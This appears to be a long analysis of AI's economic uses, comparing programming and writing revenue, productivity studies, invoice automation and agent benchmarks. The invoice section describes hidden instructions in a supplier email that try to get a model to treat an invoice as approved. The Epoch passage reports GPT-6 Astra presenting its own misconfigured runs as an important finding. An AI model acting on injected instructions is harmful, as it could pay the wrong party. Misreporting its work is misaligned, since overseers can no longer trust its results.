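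Writing outnumbers code by about two to one when Anthropic counts outputs, although coding was the largest category on Claude.ai when it counted occupations. The data come from different months and slightly different products, but the change of method probably matters more. If a programmer asks why a test keeps failing, the occupational count records a computer task, while the output count records an explanation. Both methods are valid, but they can give quite different impressions of what people use Claude for.

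About 35 percent of these conversations were personal on weekdays, rising to just under half at weekends. More than a quarter of work conversations in chat and Cowork produced documents or reports (20 percent) or email drafts (7 percent). Another 9 percent produced explanations, and 6 percent produced analyses or summaries.

Some of this writing is already moving to agents. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. A firm that publishes hundreds of product descriptions this way is running something close to a business process, even though its product is text.

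### Why Claude's traffic is not the market

In Menlo Ventures' 2025 estimates, Anthropic had a larger share of the coding market than of overall business spending on language models. Its traffic therefore probably contains a higher proportion of code than the market as a whole.

The API sample also covers only part of Anthropic's business. It came from a pool of customers that accounted for about half of the API use Anthropic sold directly, and it left out everything sold through cloud marketplaces. In the first half of 2026, metered use made up 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue and marketplace sales made up 48 percent. If all the marketplace sales were metered, direct API sales were 32 percent of revenue, or 40 percent of metered revenue. The proportions may have been different in August 2025, but the sample could easily have come from customers who accounted for only half of that 40 percent,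 or a fifth of metered use. Large banks and insurers often keep their data with a cloud provider and may prefer to buy Claude there too, in which case the Index would miss a lot of back-office work.

Software firms that resell Claude also make the results harder to interpret. A student's request to a coding tool built on Claude and an accountant's request to a tax product both reach Anthropic as business traffic, so it isn't obvious which way this biases the results.

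TechInformed reports, from separate data on workers' messages, that workers in sales, marketing and communications used AI more for sales and marketing tasks, and that financial and tax work was more common in finance and insurance. Industries differed more clearly in which tasks people had tried than in how many messages they sent about them. This fits the Census picture of firms using AI in a few places and still finding out what it is good for.

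### From trying agents to relying on them

A firm can use models every day without automating any process. In McKinsey's survey, nearly nine in ten respondents reported using AI, but only about one in ten reported scaled agents, meaning agents taken beyond trials and into wider use, even in the business functions where these were most common. An insurer testing an agent on 200 claims would count as using AI but not as having scaled an agent. Only 37 percent of respondents reported that AI had had any effect on operating profit.

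Few companies have scaled their use of agents. This may be because most have barely started, in which case process automation could grow a lot. Or trials may be failing to turn into working systems, and the number could stay low for years. One survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because a company in the middle of a successful trial gives the same answer as one about to abandon its trial.

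Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, gives some idea of what moving beyond trials involves. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses often required reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. They also described few layoffs but less hiring. As Claude customers, these companies are more likely than most to have had good experiences with it. Still, if much of the value comes from reorganisation, the number of requests a company sends to a model is a poor guide to how much the company gains.

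### Shares of use and shares of employment

By mid-2026, computer and mathematical tasks made up roughly 30 percent of Claude use in Anthropic's data, but jobs in those fields made up only about 4 percent of American employment. If people in those jobs made all of those requests, they would use Claude about ten times as much, on average, as workers in other jobs. Managers made up 7 percent of the workforce, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of sessions.

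The factor of ten is rough, because the requests come from all over the world and the employment figures cover only the United States, which accounted for about a fifth of Claude.ai use in August 2025. In addition, many people who ask for code work in jobs other than programming. The tasks people give Claude can differ greatly from their jobs. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents to a survey Anthropic linked to its usage data, so most of what they ask Claude to do is evidently not management.

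Even so, the gap is much too large for these problems to explain, and it is the main reason to expect growth outside programming. Most people work in jobs where Claude is still little used. In a separate study of the labour market, Anthropic compared actual use with an outside estimate of what language models could do in theory. By that estimate, models could perform 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs and 90 percent of those in office and administrative jobs. But the estimate considers each task separately, whereas a clerk who processes invoices has to work with a particular firm's ledger, suppliers and rules.

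## Why did programming become the first large market, and why does writing earn less?

Programmers use language models much more than other workers do, and writing earns much less than programming. The way firms check, store and pay for code explains a good deal of the difference. Model ability alone does not explain it, because models could write a decent business letter before they could reliably fix a bug.

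### What favours programming

In the earlier example of the online shop whose refunds leave out the delivery charge, the complaint, the refund code and any error messages are all text, which language models read and produce. Much of an insurance claims handler's work, by contrast, arrives as scanned forms, photographs and phone calls. Models also have a huge amount of good code on the internet to learn from, as Tan points out in *Where Enterprises are Actually Adopting AI* (2026), an analysis for the venture capital firm a16z.

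Code is also easy to check. A programmer can write a test that buys a $40 kettle with $5 delivery, returns it, and checks that the refund is $45. A computer runs the test in a fraction of a second. If the refund comes out at $40, a coding agent can read the failure and try again without help. An agent that fixes such a bug 60 percent of the time per attempt would succeed about 97 percent of the time with four attempts, if the attempts were independent. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain is smaller, but a good test can still make an unreliable model useful. An accountant who uses a model to write a tactful letter has no such test and has to read every draft.

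AI companies can use the same kind of test to train their models. A company gives a model a programming problem, has it write many solutions, runs the tests on each one, and adjusts the model to make solutions like the successful ones more likely. This form of reinforcement learning can run for millions of attempts without a person reading any of them. To train a model on letters this way, the company needs people or another model to grade the drafts, and graders disagree about style.

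Mistakes in code are usually easy to undo. Programmers keep code in a version-control system, most often Git, which records each set of changes as a "commit" that they can later reverse. They also work on separate branches of the code and merge a change only after colleagues have had a chance to inspect it, as Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). A firm can therefore let a programming agent try things at fairly low risk, whereas if an agent pays the wrong supplier, the firm has to ask for its money back. However, reversing a faulty change to refund code doesn't repay customers who received too little while the faulty version was running.

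So many firms use Git that one coding agent can work at thousands of them with little integration effort, whereas an invoice system has to connect to each firm's own ledger and approval rules.

Programmers can also often start using a tool without waiting for a company-wide project. Tan argues that engineers like to try new tools, work alone more than most office staff, and benefit even from partial help, such as a tool that finds a bug but can't fix it. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft. They found that an engineer's odds of trying GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same second-level manager already used it. Some of that difference may exist only because similar people work in the same teams.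 Employers can also restrict which tools engineers use. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft announced that it would end most engineers' licences for Claude Code and move them to Copilot CLI, which is made by its subsidiary GitHub.

These advantages explain why programmers adopted models early, but their high spending also depends on how long the work runs. An agent repairing the refund code reads several files, edits one, runs the tests, reads the errors and starts again. Each step usually sends much of the earlier text back to the model. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for OpenAI's Codex in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. In the four weeks to June 11, 2026, only 17.3 percent of users with business accounts used Codex, but it produced 63.3 percent of the group's output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT. If all of them also used ChatGPT, the average Codex user generated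 about ten times as many tokens in Codex as the average user did in ChatGPT. Software work was the largest part of this Codex use, but not all of it.

The tasks are also getting longer. In December 2025, 2.1 percent of individual Codex users gave it at least one task that OpenAI's classifier estimated would take an experienced person eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6 percent did.

High token use can also be waste. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a Fortune report that one Meta employee used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost more than $1.4 million at list prices. One person's extra output is unlikely to have been worth that much.

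### Early experiments with programmers

The largest early experiments tested a much simpler tool, an early GitHub Copilot that mainly suggested how to complete the code a programmer was typing. Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer each gave it to a random subset of their developers. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2026) combined the results for 4,867 developers and found that the tool increased the number of completed tasks by 26 percent. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6 to 46 percent. Less-experienced developers used the tool more and gained more from it, according to MIT Sloan. Two of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, although random assignment makes it harder for that interest to affect the result.

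A trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had the opposite result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI than without it, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers thought AI had made them faster, and their estimates of its effect were too favourable by about 40 percentage points.

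The two results are compatible. Someone who has worked on a program for five years already knows where most things are, so explaining a job to a model and correcting its work may take longer than doing the job themselves. A newcomer at a large company has more to gain from suggestions. But the METR trial is a reason to be cautious about any survey in which programmers estimate their own gains.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18 percent for the original developers and 4 percent for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR also considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks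 that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, so the true gain was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

### Evidence from coding agents in 2026

Randomised trials are becoming harder to run, so the best recent evidence comes from records of developers' work. Most studies of these records count pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before merging.

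Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared Microsoft engineers who adopted a command-line coding agent in early January 2026 with a forecast of what they would have done without it, based on the output of engineers who never adopted one. Over the next four months, adopters merged 24 percent more pull requests than forecast, with an interval of 14.5 to 33.7 percent, and the gain showed no clear sign of fading. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, which supports the result. All three authors work for Microsoft.

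*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the average developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. Only part of the rise clearly came from individual developers' use of AI. Developers who used AI produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests, compared with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once. It may also have come from AI, for example through automated review, but the data aren't enough to tell.

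A public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues checked for this and found that the median pull request instead grew from 35 to 61 lines. The gain was 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 and 12 percent in older ones, where it was not statistically different from zero. This difference fits METR's first trial. The company set no limit on AI spending and encouraged its staff to experiment, so its results are closer to a best case than to an average.

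| Study | Developers | Comparison | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 at three companies | Random access to code completion | 26% more tasks |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 with long experience of their projects | AI randomly allowed by task | 19% more time |
| METR, second trial | 57, including 10 from the first | AI randomly allowed by task | 18% less time for returning developers, 4% less for new ones |
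| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Microsoft engineers | Adopters against a forecast | 24% more merged pull requests |
| He and colleagues | 802 at one company | Before and after each developer's adoption | about 50% more pull requests |

At the company in He and colleagues' study, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April spending comes to about $37 per additional pull request if AI accounted for the whole increase since early 2025, or about $61 if it accounted only for the 1.5-fold gain. Both figures are small compared with the daily cost of a programmer, who previously finished about one pull request per working day. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, a rise of about 6 percent in useful output covers the spending on tokens, leaving out review and other costs. This helps explain why firms pay for coding agents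 before anyone has measured the gain precisely.

### More code and more value

"Useful output" is the difficult part of that calculation. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who combined code completion with agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that run on their own made 180 percent more commits (saved code changes). They worked on 50 percent more projects but finished only 30 percent more releases.

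Their explanation is that each stage of software production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing a change or deciding what to release. The benefit of extra code then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If code and human effort have equal weight and both start at 1, this implies

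output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. These figures give code and human effort equal weights, an assumption made here for simplicity, but other weights also produce a ceiling.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. New apps became more common from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or users may take time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, such as a shop's refund system. This is a serious gap here, because repairing such a system can be worth a lot to the shop even though it never appears in an app store.

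People's own estimates also show a gap between speed and value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the dashboard adds little to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains. METR (2026) also analyzed seven staff members' Claude Code sessions and estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, which it treated as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

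Tan reports that a16z's portfolio companies say their best engineers have become 10 to 20 times as productive. That may be true of particular engineers on particular tasks, but company-wide studies find much smaller gains. The most optimistic careful estimate is for Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents must have at least doubled a researcher's total output there, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

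People or automated tools also have to review all this code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that human reviewers looked at fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but that measure misses bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

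A larger dataset, cited in the research review *Vibe Coding* (2026), is less encouraging. It comes from Faros AI, which monitors the work of software teams, and covers 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. Research on maintenance is mixed. He et al. cite work that finds more technical debt (shortcuts in code that make later changes harder) and a controlled experiment in which later developers had no extra trouble with code written with AI.

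Coding agents probably give a typical software company finished work worth more than the tokens cost. The gain is much smaller than the growth in code suggests, and some of the maintenance costs may come later.

### What writing assistants save

Early experimental results showed large productivity gains in writing. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own fields, such as press releases and delicate emails. Those who could use ChatGPT took about 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work 18 percent higher. People who had written poorly without it gained the most. These gains are larger than in most programming trials, but the tasks were self-contained, so nobody had to look up a client's history or get a manager to approve the wording.

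The OpenAI study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that writing made up about 40 percent of work-related messages on personal accounts in mid-2025, more than any other use. In about two-thirds of all writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they already had. Programming made up only about 4 percent of all messages, partly because the study left out business accounts and the API.

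Trials in offices have found smaller savings than Noy and Zhang did. In an experiment covering about 7,000 people at 66 firms, Dillon and colleagues (2025) gave randomly selected workers an assistant for email, meetings and writing. Workers who used it spent about two fewer hours per week on email. Johnston and colleagues note that there was little evidence that the assistant changed the amount or type of other work people did.

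In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. The METR trial shows how wrong such estimates can be. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated a trial among its own staff and found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

### Why writing brings in little revenue

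The simplest reason writing earns less is that most drafts are short. A 300-word letter is about 400 tokens, which costs 0.8 cents at the Opus 5.5 output price of $20 per million. Drafting 20 such letters every working day would cost about $3.20 a month in output. Hidden reasoning and repeated revisions could multiply that several times, but the total would still be far below $856.

Anthropic's June 2026 figures on tokens by type of output show a similar difference. Among work conversations in chat and Cowork, those that produced an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while those that produced an explanation typically used about a fifth of the median. An app therefore took at least 15 times as many tokens as an explanation. The figures exclude Claude Code, where much of the heaviest programming happens, so the full gap between code and prose is probably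 wider.

Token use is only loosely related to the value of the work. In Anthropic's data, tasks typical of marketing managers, who earn about $80 an hour, used 2.5 times as many tokens as tasks typical of editors, who earn $37. But tasks typical of pharmacists used about a twentieth as many tokens as tasks typical of statistical assistants, even though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. A short answer can therefore be worth a great deal but earn the AI company only a few cents.

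Flat subscriptions also limit revenue. The 26 minutes a day that the civil servants estimated they saved would add up to almost nine hours in a month of 20 working days, or about $350 for an employee who costs $40 an hour. Microsoft 365 Copilot cost $30 a month when it went on sale to businesses in 2023, so Microsoft would receive less than a tenth of the value if the estimate were right and they put all the time to good use. A provider that charged much more would have to compete with other chat assistants that can draft a decent email.

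It is also hard to charge extra for better prose, because an accountant rarely learns whether a better-written letter kept a client, whereas the shop can check whether its refunds are now correct. More text doesn't necessarily attract more readers, either. Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

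Cheaper models are often good enough for writing. Opus models, Anthropic's most capable widely used models at the time, were used in 54 percent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 percent of chat and Cowork conversations. These figures compare products rather than programming and writing directly, and some chat users may use a cheaper model only because their plan gives them little access to Opus. Still, if most chat users found cheaper models inadequate for their emails and reports, more of them would probably pay for better ones.

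The time saved is also hard for an employer to use. About 17 people would each have to save 26 minutes to free one working day of seven and a half hours, and those minutes are scattered between meetings. A manager can't easily use them to employ one fewer person or take on another client. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, 86 percent said AI had made them faster, but only 27 percent said it had saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought. Those answers cover all kinds of work, but they fit the pattern in the office trials.

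Writing can earn more as part of an expensive professional service. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, reported about $200 million in annual recurring revenue within three years of its founding, according to Tan. Lawyers' time is expensive, and Harvey also searches legal sources, so its customers pay for more than prose. Revenue of this kind seldom appears under "writing" in statistics.

### Does early revenue predict the final size?

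Most of the advantages described above explain why programming took off early. They are much less useful for predicting how large it will become, which also depends on how much work there is and what it is worth. Johnston and colleagues recall the economist Paul David's account of factory electrification. Many factories at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came when they put smaller motors throughout the factory and rearranged the floor, which took decades. Early spending on motors would have been a poor guide to what electricity was eventually worth. Early spending on language models in accounts departments could also be a poor guide to their eventual value there, although many technologies that started slowly in some use stayed small in it.

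OpenAI's own staff provide a more direct test, because they have gone further in adopting AI than most companies. Engineers there were only a few months ahead of teams such as legal and recruiting. In January 2026 the engineers did more than half of their AI work in Codex, measured in output tokens, while the legal and recruiting teams hardly used it. By early April such teams did about 20 percent of their AI work in Codex, and within a month they did about 75 percent.

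Token use did not even out in the same way. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median legal employee's monthly output tokens rose 13-fold and the median researcher's more than 50-fold. Researchers are an imperfect proxy for programmers, and OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, so a firm that watches its spending would probably see less growth in both groups. But the figures suggest that technical work could keep a large lead in tokens, and so in metered revenue, even after every department has adopted agents.

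Lorica gives another reason not to expect other uses to grow as programming has. Companies may build more software as it gets cheaper, but an insurer that processes claims faster doesn't get more claims to process. The revenue pattern is recent, however. Lorica notes that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so a new model that was much better at office work could quickly change where the revenue comes from.

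Programming's early lead is therefore good evidence that firms will pay for agents when the work is long and easy to check, but weak evidence that process automation will remain a smaller market. Writing's low revenue is harder to explain by timing. Writing was already the most common use of ChatGPT at work in mid-2025, so AI companies had many users but found little to charge them for.

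## How does a model carry out a business process, and where does it fail?

Paying an invoice takes about seven steps, and a language model is useful in only some of them. Suppose the manufacturer in the earlier example orders 120 valves at $40 each. The warehouse counts 100 on arrival, but the supplier emails a PDF invoice for all 120, or $4,800 before tax.

### One invoice from arrival to payment

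The invoice arrives in a shared mailbox along with reminders, monthly statements, quotes and advertising. A fixed rule can pick out emails from a known supplier's address with a PDF attached. A model can also read the message to tell an invoice from a statement, or to detect the supplier's request to ignore the version sent on Monday. If the model misses that request, the manufacturer may pay twice. A dishonest sender can also hide instructions to the model in the email, such as a line telling it to treat the invoice as already approved.

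The software then extracts the supplier's name, order number, quantity, price, tax and total. Older systems use a template for each supplier, which might specify that the order number is always in the top right corner. When the supplier redesigns its invoice, the template extracts the wrong text or none at all. A model can usually read a layout that is new to it. But it may fill a field with a plausible wrong value, such as the delivery note number in place of the order number, where a template tends to leave the field blank. Simple arithmetic catches some of these errors, since the quantity times the price must equal the total before tax.

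The next step is a three-way match, which compares the invoice, the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. Ordinary code is better than a model at comparing 120 with 100, and it costs almost nothing to run. The model matches the supplier's "1/2in brass ball valve" to the item the purchase order lists as BV-050. If the supplier also sells a half-inch steel valve, the model might pair the wrong lines and hide a real difference in price.

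Fixed rules can do little about the missing 20 valves except hold the invoice and queue it for a clerk. A model can search the supplier's emails and the delivery note, find that the other 20 valves are due on Thursday, and draft a message asking for a corrected invoice for $4,000. This is probably where a model could save the most staff time, but it is also where it can go wrong in the most ways. It might treat the supplier's claim that it sent all 120 valves as proof that they arrived. Or it might start a dispute because it has no record that this supplier always ships in two lots and that the clerk simply waits.

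Somebody then has to approve the payment. Rules handle most of this well, for example by sending anything above $5,000 to a director and the rest to a head of department. A model can write the approver a short summary, or suggest a deputy when the approver is on holiday. But an approver who reads only the summary will miss whatever it leaves out. Companies normally don't let the person who prepares a payment approve it, and that safeguard disappears if one agent can do both.

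Posting the invoice means recording it in the ledger under the right account, tax code and month. Fixed rules can choose the account when a supplier always sells the same kind of thing. When purchases vary, a model can choose it from the description and the order. For example, valves for repairs are a running cost, but valves for a new production line are part of the cost of that line, which the company spreads over several years. A wrong choice is hard to spot because the ledger still balances and the supplier still gets paid.

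Finally, the accounting system sends the bank a payment instruction on the due date. A model adds very little here, and there are good reasons to keep it out. In a common fraud, someone posing as the supplier emails new bank details. The usual defence is to require somebody to ring the supplier on a number already on file. That rule should apply even if a model classifies the email as genuine, because the bank may not be able to recover the money.

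### Fixed workflows and agents

A company can use a model in this process through a fixed workflow or as an agent. In a fixed workflow, programmers write the seven steps in code, which calls the model at set points. The code might send the PDF to the model, require six named fields in return, check the arithmetic and select the next step. The model has no access to the bank system. An agent receives a goal, such as "deal with the invoices in this mailbox", and tools for reading email, searching the order system and writing to the ledger. It chooses which tools to use and in what order.

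The workflow is cheaper to run and easier to test, but it can only handle cases its programmers foresaw. The agent can look for the missing valves in places nobody listed, but it can also look in the wrong places, skip a check or stop early.

For *AutomationBench*, Shepard and Salimans (2026) built simulated versions of 47 applications, including email, calendars and spreadsheets, and wrote tasks in sales, marketing, operations, customer support, finance and human resources. Both work for Zapier, a company that connects business applications to one another.

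In one task, a video meeting clashes with a calendar event. The model must find the company's priority rules in a spreadsheet, see that a meeting with the chief technology officer outranks one with outside guests, mark the lower-priority meeting as rescheduled, and post both meeting IDs in the right chat channel. A partner emails to ask for the opposite result, but under the rules the model must ignore such requests. A program then checks the final state of the applications, with no partial credit.

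Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score in April 2026, at 9.9 percent, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5 percent. But Haiku scored 97 percent on a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions. Small models such as Haiku reached about 80 to 100 percent on the regular tasks when Shepard and Salimans gave them hints that included which functions to call in each application, but not the values to enter. Giving a model only the tools it needed, without the hints, helped much less, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 9.6 to 14.3 percent.

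So most of the difficulty was in working out what to do and where to look, which programmers settle in advance when they write a fixed workflow. Shepard and Salimans drew on workflows that had gone badly for Zapier's customers, and they made tasks harder if models found them too easy, so the 9.9 percent is not an estimate of how many business processes a model can run. Models have also improved since April.

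A company can combine the two designs. A fixed workflow could handle the invoices that match, while an agent investigates the rest. The agent would be allowed to read records and draft emails, but not to change the ledger.

### The arithmetic of reliability

Small error rates add up quickly in a long process. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the steps succeed or fail independently, then

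probability that the whole process succeeds = pⁿ

Ten steps at 99 percent each give 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. At 95 percent each, they give about 60 percent.

| Success rate of each step | 7 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| 99% | 93% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 70% | 60% | 21% |

Thirty steps is a realistic number for an agent. Opus 4.7 used its tools an average of 29.8 times per task in Shepard and Salimans's test. An agent can often recover from one failed call.

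In theory, checks and retries improve these figures a lot. Suppose a step succeeds 95 percent of the time, a check catches every failure, and the model tries once more after each failure. The step now succeeds 99.75 percent of the time, and all ten steps in a sequence succeed about 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without the check and retry. If the check catches only four out of five failures, all ten steps succeed about 89 percent of the time, and most of the remaining failures are undetected errors.

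A company can also accept that some cases won't finish automatically, and concentrate on avoiding unnoticed mistakes. If 1,000 invoices go through ten steps, each done correctly 99 percent of the time, with no retries, about 904 come out right and 96 wrong. If a final check then stops nine out of ten of the wrong ones, and mistakenly stops 5 percent of the right ones, about 860 invoices go through correctly, about 130 go to a person as exceptions, and about 10 go through with an error. A stricter check would let fewer errors through but send more good invoices to staff, whose time usually costs far more than the tokens.

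All of these calculations assume that errors are independent, but real errors tend to fall on the same cases. Suppose one invoice in 20 is such a bad scan that every step fails, while every step succeeds on the others. Each step then has a success rate of 95 percent, and so does the whole process, compared with 60 percent if the errors were independent. But retrying the bad invoices doesn't help, because the scan is just as bad the second time. A second model that checks the first may not help either, if both misread the same smudge.

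*τ-bench* (Yao and colleagues, 2024), an early test of customer service agents, had models follow a written policy while serving customers of a simulated shop and a simulated airline. Another model played the customer. GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, completed about 61 percent of the shop tasks in a single run, but just under 25 percent in all eight runs. If each run had an independent 61 percent chance of success, the model would have completed only about 2 percent of the tasks in all eight. So it could do some tasks reliably while repeatedly failing others.

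Those scores are now out of date. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 completed 98.7 percent of the tasks in a later, telecoms version of the test. But Shepard and Salimans point out that each task in the τ-bench family stays within one application, whereas handling even a simple invoice involves email, an order system, warehouse records and a ledger.

A model can also repeat the same error across cases. If it misinterprets one supplier's discount, it may get all of that supplier's invoices wrong, whereas a tired clerk's typo affects only one. The repeated error is easier to find than the typo, but more expensive if nobody checks for it.

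### Tests on office work

Benchmarks cover office work more thinly than programming. In *A benchmark map of the US economy*, Mercor, a company that makes tests and training data for AI developers, counted the occupations with at least one task covered by five or more benchmark questions. These included 29 of the 36 computer and mathematical occupations, but only 21 of the 51 office and administrative ones.

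The results also depend heavily on how much of the job a test includes. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) uses single pieces of work from 44 occupations, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Experienced professionals compare the model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71 percent of these comparisons. gu-log's *An Epoch AI Researcher Tested It* (2026) contrasts the resulting headlines about "human expert parity" with a trial by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI. Ho gave models three everyday tasks of 30 to 60 minutes each, and they failed all three.

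The two results are compatible. In GDPval, the model starts with a clear brief and the right files and only has to produce a document, which is closer to one step of the invoice process than to the whole process.

TheAgentCompany (Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes more of the surrounding work by simulating a small software firm with its own file storage, project tracker and chat system, in which other models play the colleagues. The best agent completed 24 percent of the 175 tasks at first and about 30 percent in 2025, at roughly $4 per task. Finance was one of the weak areas. Agents struggled with complicated screens, information spread over several documents, and asking colleagues the right questions. All of these matter in an accounts department, although the scores are too old to show what models can do now.

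The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests models on 240 real freelance projects that took people a median of 11.5 hours. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept each result. In October 2025, the best model produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of projects. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent by July 2026. It had a budget of up to $150 per project, while other models had $50, and it attempted only 218 of the projects. Its score is 14.6 percent if the other 22 count as failures.

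Many of these projects involve 3D models, architecture or video, so they are weak evidence about how well agents process invoices. But having a second agent check the work may help there too. The newer agents worked with one that opened each file, compared it with the client's brief and sent the work back if it found problems. The Center for AI Safety thinks this checking is how extra spending led to better work.

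These are some of the best scores from 2026:

| Test | Work | Best score | Model and month |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Tasks across several business applications | 9.9% of tasks | Claude Opus 4.7, April |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 16.1% of projects | Claude Fable 5, July |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, law and consulting tasks of several hours | 75.5% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, September |
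| Epoch AI's test | Epoch's own research, writing and design | 82% of requirements, no task good enough | Claude Fable 5.2, November |
| ORGWorld | Simulated nine-hour workdays | 69.6% of workdays | Claude Fable 5.2, December |

The APEX-Agents score comes from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* and the ORGWorld score from EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Agents did much worse on a July benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, completing only about a quarter of its tasks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026). Averaging these scores would mean very little, because the tests differ in how hard the tasks are, how strict the grading is and which models were available. The spread between models is more useful to a buyer. Of the 18 models in ORGWorld, 13 completed fewer than 20 percent of the workdays,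 so a company that picks a cheaper model may get a far less capable agent than the headline score suggests.

In the first round of a small test, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results as they would a colleague's, which is close to the standard an employer would apply. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

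In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that the models failed, since Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement.

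The November round tested six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met Epoch's employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, even though they score about the same on Epoch's general index of benchmarks.

Epoch has, however, partly automated one job. It removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow as models' work no longer needs correction. If they are right, the economic return from a task may stay small for a long time and then rise quickly. An accounts department could see that rise sooner than a research group, because more of its work is short and well defined. Anthropic found in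 its usage data from November 2025 that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

### When a model reports success

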